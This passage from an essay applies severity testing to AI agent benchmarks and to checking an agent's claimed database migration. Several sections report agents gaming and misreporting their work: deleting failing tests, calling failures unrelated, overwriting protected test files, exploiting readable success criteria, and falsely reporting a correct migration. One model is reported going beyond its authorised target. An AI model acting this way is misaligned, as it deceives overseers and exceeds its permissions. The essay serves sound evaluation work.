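The shop could give Agent A the 80 kinds of task it handles and leave the rest to staff. With Agent B, staff would have to check everything. But a shop with a very severe check might prefer B, because it could let B retry, and B would almost always succeed within four attempts.

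An agent can score high on consistency without succeeding, since one that does nothing will fail every ordinary task every time and score 1. With few runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that passes each task half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its score over five runs will average 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare an agent's ordinary accuracy with its accuracy after small changes, such as a tool timing out, a database returning its fields in a different order, or a customer rephrasing a request. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. A pass rate has the same weakness, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one failed task.

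Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find simple, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

Much of that fall comes from requiring four successes in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance on each question would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. But nobody could have predicted the fall from the single-try score alone, because if each model had always failed the same 3% of groups and passed the rest, the stricter score would have stayed at 97%. Given four tries, the top five models passed every group at least once, so their failures were occasional slips rather than fixed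 gaps in ability.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so their scores probably exaggerate how often models get simple questions wrong in general. They also tested single answers rather than agents. If an agent needed 20 correct answers in a row and had a 97% chance of getting each one right, it would finish 54% of its tasks, though real agents can often notice a mistake and recover.

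### From benchmark tasks to a general ability

Even a perfectly measured success rate describes only tasks like the ones in the benchmark. It shows a general ability only if the benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that an AI system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but had no common sense would have scored just as well, so the score is not a severe test of the broader claim about reasoning.

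Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this into a procedure. The evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If the conclusion is "this agent will handle our refunds", the assumptions would include that the benchmark's refund rules resemble the shop's and that its simulated customers behave like real ones.

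The assumption about customers is doubtful. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the simulator could therefore move an agent's score by more than the lead reported in many announcements.

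Caban proposes multiplying the share of validity that survives each stage of an evaluation. If choosing the tasks loses 30%, simulating users loses 20% and judging the results loses 25%, the evaluation retains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban acknowledges that this is a heuristic, not a theorem, and none of the benchmarks he examined had the data to estimate the last factor. Errors at different stages can also cancel, as the false passes and false fails did above. The 42% is best read as a warning that several tolerable faults can add up to a serious one.

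Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two judges who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree 82% of the time. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the survey doesn't show how common the omission is across the field.

Mayo tests a broad claim by testing many local ones and letting the results inform a judgement about the larger theory. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) reports the objection that, if a theory passes only when all its local claims pass, each added claim lowers its probability of passing. An agent with ten skills, each with an independent 95% chance of passing its test, would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. This makes a full set of passes hard to obtain, but it doesn't make a full set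 weak evidence. A single "fail" would also hide the fact that an agent had passed nine of the ten tests, so an evaluator should report the ten results separately.

### Claims that a model can't do something

Safety evaluations are often meant to show the opposite, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The same standard applies, so a model's failures are good evidence that it lacks the ability only if the test would probably have revealed the ability in a model that had it.

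Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, work out the statistics. The evaluator chooses a threshold *p₀*, runs *n* independent trials, counts the successes, and tests whether the model's true success rate is below *p₀*. If there were no successes at all, the severity is the probability that a model at the threshold would have succeeded at least once:

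> severity of "the true success rate is below p₀" = 1 − (1 − p₀)^n

If all 100 trials fail, the claim that the success rate is below 5% has a severity of 0.99, "below 1%" has 0.63, and "below 0.1%" has only 0.10. A success rate of 0.1% could still matter for a task like designing a weapon, because a determined user can try thousands of times. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

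They also offer ways to run fewer trials. One lets the evaluator check results as they arrive and stop early, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the ability is absent. The evaluator fixes the stopping rule in advance and includes it in the error rates, unlike a researcher who stops once the result is favourable. Evaluators who test for several abilities at once need a further correction, for the same reason as a shop that tests 20 agents.

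OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". The sentence reporting these results doesn't give the number of trials. Even 20 independent trials without a violation would be plenty to show that the new model does this less often, since a model with a 48% rate would get through all 20 without a violation only about twice in a million attempts. But 20 would be far too few to show that it almost never does this, because the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 14%.

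Faulty checks also weaken tests for dangerous abilities, where the more dangerous error is a false fail, meaning that the check rejects a real success. If a check passes only half of a model's real successes, 100 recorded failures test the claim that its success rate is below 1% with a severity of 0.39 instead of 0.63. Anthropic's low first score on CORE-Bench came partly from a check that rejected correct answers. The same fault would have been alarming in a test for dangerous abilities.

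A model that fails a benchmark might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but can't show how far the system might exceed it. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem in social science. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model was poor at predicting events in young people's lives, and researchers wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too little data or unmeasured factors.

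An evaluator can reduce this doubt by planting what the test is supposed to find and checking whether the test finds it. Xu and colleagues tested a procedure that searches for types of task on which a chosen method loses its advantage. They built such a weakness into simulated data with 200 tasks, and the procedure found and confirmed it in 64.6% of trials. A report of "no weakness found" would therefore have a severity of about 0.65 in that setting, and probably less in their real experiments, which had only 40 tasks for confirmation.

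### The case for plain pass rates

Plain pass rates take little work to produce once a benchmark exists, and everyone can calculate them the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues say shared benchmarks have given universities and companies a common measure of progress. They add that when a new training method raises scores on several benchmarks, it also tends to help on new, real tasks.

Ranking agents also requires less information than measuring their success rates. If a check has the same *f* and *s* for every agent, and passes right work more often than wrong work, the corrected rates are always in the same order as the pass rates. The robot benchmarks that Song and colleagues repaired are consistent with this, because better checks lowered or raised the scores but did not change the rankings.

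The agents' ranking can change when *f* differs between them. If Agent A passes 80% of tasks with an *f* of 0.4, and Agent B passes 78% with an *f* of 0.1, their corrected success rates are 67% and 76%. In practice, stronger tests moved the top agent on SWE-bench Verified to fifth place. Almost no correction would reverse a gap of 40 points, but one could reverse a gap of two or three points between leading agents.

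Small benchmarks make such gaps even less certain. In September, Vals AI ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on an index of AI research tasks, with 35.03% against 32.10% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 led on four of the index's five tasks. If each task were a coin toss between two equally good models, there would be a 37.5% chance that one of them won at least four. This calculation ignores the size of each win, which may be better evidence, but five tasks are too few to predict much about how the models would do on a sixth. A buyer can reasonably use a plain pass rate to draw up a shortlist, but it is a poor way to choose between the top two agents.

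Gathering the extra information need not take much work either. An evaluator can have someone carefully recheck only a random sample of the shortlisted agents' passes and fails. The table uses invented results to show how the two kinds of report might describe the same refund agent.

| | Confirmation-based report | Report that shows severity |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Passed 80% of tasks | Passed 80 of 100 tasks; if they are independent, the severity for a true pass rate above 75% is 0.90 |
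| Errors of the check | Not given | The check passed 20% of this agent's wrong work and all of its correct work, so the corrected success rate is about 75% |
| Failure modes probed | Not given | Missing refunds, wrong orders and wrong amounts, but not declined transfers |
| Selection | "Our best agent yet" | Best of 20 on an earlier set of tasks; the score comes from new ones |
| Repeated runs | Not given | Passed 62 of the 100 tasks in all four runs |
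| General ability | "Handles refunds reliably" | Tested on dollar refunds with simulated customers; other currencies untested |
| Absent behaviour | "Never refunds a stranger" | No refunds to strangers in 100 attempts to trick it; severity 0.99 for a rate below 5%, and 0.63 for a rate below 1% |

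## Questions to ask of a passing result

Suppose the shop asks an agent to copy 10,000 records from its old customer database to its new one. Forty minutes later the agent writes, "I migrated all 10,000 records, and all 42 tests pass." The agent wrote the tests itself. The owner wants to know whether it is safe to delete the old database tonight.

The nine questions below apply the severity requirement to a single passing result. Mayo did not propose them, but benchmark builders already ask versions of several. They start with the claim because the other answers depend on it.

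| Question | What it guards against | Evidence that answers it | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is claimed? | Reading a narrow pass as a broad success | A written task claim, split into facts that someone can look up | The pass supports only "the check returned a pass" |
| 2. In which ways could it be false? | Failures nobody thought to look for | A list from people who know the work, plus past faults | The pass rules out no particular failure |
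| 3. Which of these would the check have caught, and how is that known? | A check that looks at the wrong thing | Catch rates for each failure mode or, failing that, a reading of the check's code | Assume that the failure may still be there |
| 4. Would an agent that did nothing pass? | Credit for no work | A run of the check on the starting state | Do the run before relying on the pass |
| 5. Does the check reject planted wrong solutions and accept correct alternatives? | Checks that are too lenient or too strict | Counts of both | Quote no severity for the check |
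| 6. Who wrote the check, and could the agent see or change it? | Work fitted to the check, or a check fitted to the work | The author's name, file permissions and a history of changes | Treat the pass as a self-report |
| 7. How many attempts did the agent make, and did it report them all? | One lucky pass among many fails | The full transcript | Run a hidden check once on the final work |
| 8. Does the check share its blind spots with the agent? | Two copies of the same mistake agreeing | A check by someone who has not seen the agent's work | Count the report and the check as one piece of evidence |
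| 9. Does the pass survive a rerun or a varied task? | Luck, and results that depend on one set-up | Repeats from a clean start, and runs on other data | Limit the claim to this one run |

### Settling what the agent claimed

"All 42 tests pass" is easy to confirm, but "I migrated all 10,000 records" is vaguer than it looks. It may not include closed accounts, and the agent may have merged two records that shared an email address. The owner settles on a stricter claim: every customer in the old database has exactly one record in the new one, every field has the same value apart from agreed format changes, and the old database is unchanged.

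An agent that does the work may not notice such gaps in its instructions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's work, then wrote tests from the specification. In 91% of runs, the second copy raised at least one open question about the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left some points of one specification open. The second copy raised two of these in most runs, while neither came up in the builder's own tests. Sion and April propose that, before the work starts, a person approve a "Verification Contract" that lists what must be demonstrated, with what evidence, and which questions are still open.

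The claim about the records could be false in at least these ways:

- Some customers are missing, or appear twice.
- One customer's address is on another customer's record.
- Long names have lost their last letters.
- ZIP codes have lost their leading zeros.
- Dates have the day and month swapped.
- The agent changed something in the old database while reading it.

Staff who use the old database every day can add to the list. They know, for example, that 80 customers have two addresses and that the new database has room for only one.

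### What the 42 tests could have caught

A developer at the shop opens the test file. Each test runs the agent's conversion code on a made-up customer and compares the output with an expected value. The tests would catch a lost zero if one of the made-up customers had a ZIP code beginning with zero. But because none of them reads the new database, they would still pass if the agent had stopped after 6,000 records, or had written the conversion code and never run it on the real records.

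So an agent that moved nothing could pass, much as an agent that does nothing passes 38% of Tau-bench's airline tasks. Running the check before the work starts exposes this. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) adds a harder condition, that a check must also fail when the agent has done everything except the key step. For the migration, the check would have to fail on a new database with 10,000 rows of unconverted data.

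The figure of 42 might include tests that never ran. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 37 Terminal-Bench tasks and found that the software counted skipped tests as passes on 35 of them.

A large number of tests isn't reassuring by itself. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation at Meta in which 57% of AI-written tests passed reliably and only 25% ran any code that the existing tests had missed. In 55.7% of the runs in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, the agent never measured which parts of the code its tests had reached. Some agents recognised behaviour as wrong and still wrote tests that accepted it.

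*FeatureArc*, in which agents built software features in stages, shows how little it can mean when an agent's work passes the agent's own tests. Wang and colleagues found that 73.8% of stages ended with those tests passing. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The published counts imply that the agents' own tests passed at about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that failed them. A pass therefore had a severity of only about 0.30, the share of failing stages at which the agent's own tests did not pass.

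In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that ten agents' own checks did better, catching 61% of wrong solutions and clearing 90% of correct ones. The tasks were different, and the timing may matter too. Luo and colleagues examined the first complete solution, whereas the *FeatureArc* figures describe the end of a stage, when the agent had already repaired some of what its tests caught. The migration agent also reported at the end, once all its tests passed, so the lower *FeatureArc* figure is probably the better guide.

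### Trying the check on wrong and right work

A check that rejects everything will catch every planted fault, and this is a risk when AI models write the checks. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks and tested each check on hidden solutions, some correct and some wrong. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed further, about nine in ten rejections of correct solutions came from checks that had rejected every solution to their task.

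One of these checks, for a banking task, failed all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. The migration could have a similar problem if the shop had agreed to add country codes but a check required phone numbers to be exactly as the old database stored them.

Tuzikov (2026), in *RoboBugBench*, tested a check for repairs to robot software on both correct fixes and counterfeit patches, which hid a failure without fixing it. The original rule accepted all 11 counterfeits. A stricter rule, which compared records of how the robot behaved, rejected four of them, for a severity of 0.36. It rejected no correct fixes, but there were only five, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control robots and other equipment. A rule that rejected 45% of correct fixes would still accept all five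 about 5% of the time.

### Access and attempts

The agent wrote the 42 tests, so it could also change them. Suppose the transcript shows that there were once 44, and that the agent deleted two as "outdated" after they failed. "All 42 tests pass" is literally true, but the owner should have someone restore those two tests and find out why they failed.

Agents often explain away test failures. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent called the failure unrelated or said it existed before its changes. The agent had run the same test on the original code to confirm this in only 23 of those 321 stages.

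Even if the agent didn't write the check, being able to edit or read it can undermine the result. The benchmark SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* shows that an agent could overwrite the files without the password and score 100%. Read access alone can distort the work. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) describes an agent that could read the success criteria for a robot's sweeping task. The instruction was to pick up a broom, but the agent recorded a rule against using it because the check didn't test whether the broom was used.

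In the migration, the agent could write to the old database as well as the new one. If it wrongly "corrected" a name in both, the two would still match. The shop needs to compare the new records with a backup from before the agent started.

A report should show how retries affected the result, although retries are not always a reason for suspicion. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on simulated robot tasks, some of which let the agent reset the scene. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 34% of the 456 hardest tasks when judged by its final result, and on 26% when only its work before any reset counted. The 26% is the more relevant figure for anyone planning to use the agent where mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

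### Shared mistakes and reruns

Suppose the old database wrote dates with the month first until 2019 and the day first afterwards, but the agent assumed the day always came first. Its conversion code would then swap the day and month in the older dates, and its tests would expect the swapped values. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) explains that this can happen because the model reads the faulty code when it writes the tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most programs that failed held-out tests had passed the agent's own tests.

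A fresh copy of the model may catch some faults that the builder misses. Sion and April planted 46 faults in versions of their three services. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of them on average, and the fresh copy's tests caught 95.4%. Tests by GPT-5.5, from a different company, caught no more than the builder's. That comparison involved only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests.

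The builder had understood the specifications correctly in all 15 runs. Its tests missed cases but did not repeat a misreading, which may be why they did so much better than the agents' tests in *FeatureArc*. The mistake about dates is a misreading that a second copy of the model might also make, so a member of staff who remembers the 2019 change would be a better choice to do the comparison. The expected values should not come from the agent's conversion code, because the dates would then match even if the code were wrong.

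Rerunning the 42 tests takes little effort, and rerunning the migration is worthwhile. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' tests with human ones and found that the agents' tests were more likely to give different results from one run to the next. Totals can hide this instability. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which 22 of 100 robot trials changed outcome on a rerun, while the overall success rate stayed the same. The developer should therefore migrate the records again into an empty database and compare the two results record by record.

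Varying the task is less important here because the owner needs these 10,000 records to be right and may never migrate customers again. If the shop wants to use the same program for its suppliers next week, someone should try it on supplier records first.

### Adding a row count, a sample and planted faults

The developer starts with a row count and finds 10,000 rows in each database. An empty database would fail this check, so an agent that did nothing would no longer pass. But 10,000 blank rows would pass, and so would a database with 50 customers missing and 50 duplicated. Counting distinct customer numbers would expose both faults, but not a record with the right number and another customer's address.

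Next, a reviewer picks 300 customers at random from the backup, looks each of them up in the new database and compares every field. All 300 match. If 1% of the records were wrong, the chance of picking none of them would be:

> 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

That is about 5%, or 4.7% after accounting for the reviewer never picking the same customer twice. The sample has therefore tested the claim "fewer than 1% of the records are wrong" with a severity of about 0.95. But 1% of the records is 100 customers. The sample would miss an error affecting only 10 customers about 74% of the time, and an error affecting one customer 97% of the time.

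The sample must be random, because the first 300 rows may all belong to the oldest customers. Even a random sample can miss a small group. If the agent had spoiled all 80 records with two addresses, a random sample of 300 would still have a 9% chance of including none of them. Checking all 80 separately would be easy.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. To test this, a colleague mixes 40 altered records in with the 300 without saying which they are. Ten have another customer's address, ten a shortened name, ten a ZIP code without its zero, and ten a date with the day and month swapped. The reviewer catches only six of the ten swapped dates but all the other errors. At that rate, if 1% of the records have swapped dates, the chance that the reviewer finds none of them is about 16% instead of 5%.

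The table shows which claims the evidence supports as it accumulates. The numbers are severities.

| Claim | 42 tests | Plus row count | Plus 300 compared records | Plus planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversion code works on the agent's examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The new database has 10,000 rows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer than 1% of the records are wrong | No | No | 0.95 if the reviewer notices every error | 0.95 for addresses, names and ZIP codes, 0.84 for dates |
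| Every record is right | No | No | 0.03 | 0.03 at most |
| The old database is unchanged | No | No | No | No |

Ten planted faults of each kind give only a rough estimate of how often the reviewer misses one. A reviewer who missed a quarter of shortened names would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, and the severity for names would then be about 0.90.

Planting the faults showed where to look next. The developer writes a script that compares all 10,000 dates with the backup, using the rule that staff remember from 2019. Suppose it finds 40 swapped dates. The claim that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong may well be true, but the agent's report that it had migrated all of them correctly was false. This reviewer had about a 48% chance of missing all 40, so the clean sample was not very surprising.

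A script should compare every field that the agent copied unchanged, because it can check 10,000 values in seconds. People are more useful for checking the converted fields, where someone has to decide what the right value is. They can also compare the old database with its backup, which would settle the last row of the table.

### Existing practice

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, contains the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to measure, whether a pass means that the agent did the task, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. The paper applies the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their checks, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

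The checklist overlaps with several of the nine questions, including whether the agent could reach the answers and whether a comparison of states includes things that should have stayed the same. Another item is to investigate results that look too good. In CVE-Bench, for example, agents kept passing one kind of attack, and Zhu and colleagues discovered that the agents could reach a supposedly restricted server directly.

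But the checklist is for whole benchmarks, and it gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies. One item is whether the developers measured the quality of their tests. As that item is worded, a benchmark can earn the point even if the measurement shows that the tests are poor. Someone relying on a particular pass needs to know what the measurement showed.

Experts applied the checklist by hand, which is slow. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead. It read the instructions, software environment and tests of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and reported that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault, meaning one that made the task unsolvable as written.

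The auditing agent is also a check, and its makers measured its errors. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults that it reported. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and the auditor clearly identified 14 of them. A clean audit therefore has a severity of about 0.67 against faults of that kind. Audits like this can show that a test is unfair or too loose, but not whether a particular agent took advantage of it.

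*Embodied First Exam* comes closest to a severe test of the checks themselves. Every task must fail when the robot does nothing, and pass with a reference solution if there is one. Before adding a group of tasks, Wang and colleagues also tell an agent to pass them without solving them. If it succeeds on any task, they leave out the whole group until they have fixed the check. Unlike ordinary planted faults, this tests the check against an agent that is trying to pass.

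How much such a trial shows depends on how hard the agent tries. If a determined agent could fool a check in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt would fail 90% of the time. The chance of missing such a weakness would fall below 5% only after 29 independent failures. The shop could run a small version of the trial by asking another agent to satisfy the row count on an empty copy of the database without migrating anyone. That agent would probably succeed within minutes by adding 10,000 blank rows.

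Li and colleagues compare twelve benchmarks, only three of which report how often their checks are wrong. They recommend rechecking a random sample of passes and publishing the share that turn out to be failures. Users could use that share, unlike a test's severity, to judge how far to trust a pass from the same agent on similar tasks.

### When a weak check is enough

Answering all nine questions for every task would take more effort than many tasks justify. Sion and April suggest matching the evidence to the risk, as the standard DO-178C does for aircraft software. They would accept a few example-based tests for a tool that formats text, but for code that controls access to private documents, they would want tests that catch every fault planted in the access checks.

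Caban proposes a similar scale for agreement between judges, using Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The proposed minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judging safety or bias, and 0.80 for deciding whether to release a system. These numbers can't serve as thresholds for severity, because judges can agree and all be wrong.

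For the migration, the owner can compare the cost of checking with the expected loss it would prevent. The 300 comparisons take about a minute each, so they cost $150 at $30 an hour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that at least 1% of the records are wrong, and that repairing them after deleting the old database would cost $5,000. The expected loss is $500, and a sample with a severity of 0.95 would prevent about $475 of it, so the comparisons are worth doing.

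If the shop keeps the old database for another month, a repair might cost only $200. The sample would then save about $19 on average, and the owner could reasonably settle for the row count. Storing the old database for a month probably costs less than any of the stronger checks, but it only helps if someone notices the error within that month. Swapped birthdays might go unnoticed until the shop sends its next birthday vouchers.

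Stricter checks also waste time when they reject good work. As Sion and April first ran them, the second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. The software that ran the tests was mainly responsible, but the number fell only to 8 after they corrected it. A team that had to stop every good migration for an afternoon would soon start ignoring the check.

Some actions can't be undone. If the agent's next job is to email all 10,000 customers their new account details, checking the sent messages won't take back an address that went to a stranger. The shop needs to run the severe test before sending, for example by having the agent write the emails to a file and comparing every address with the backup.
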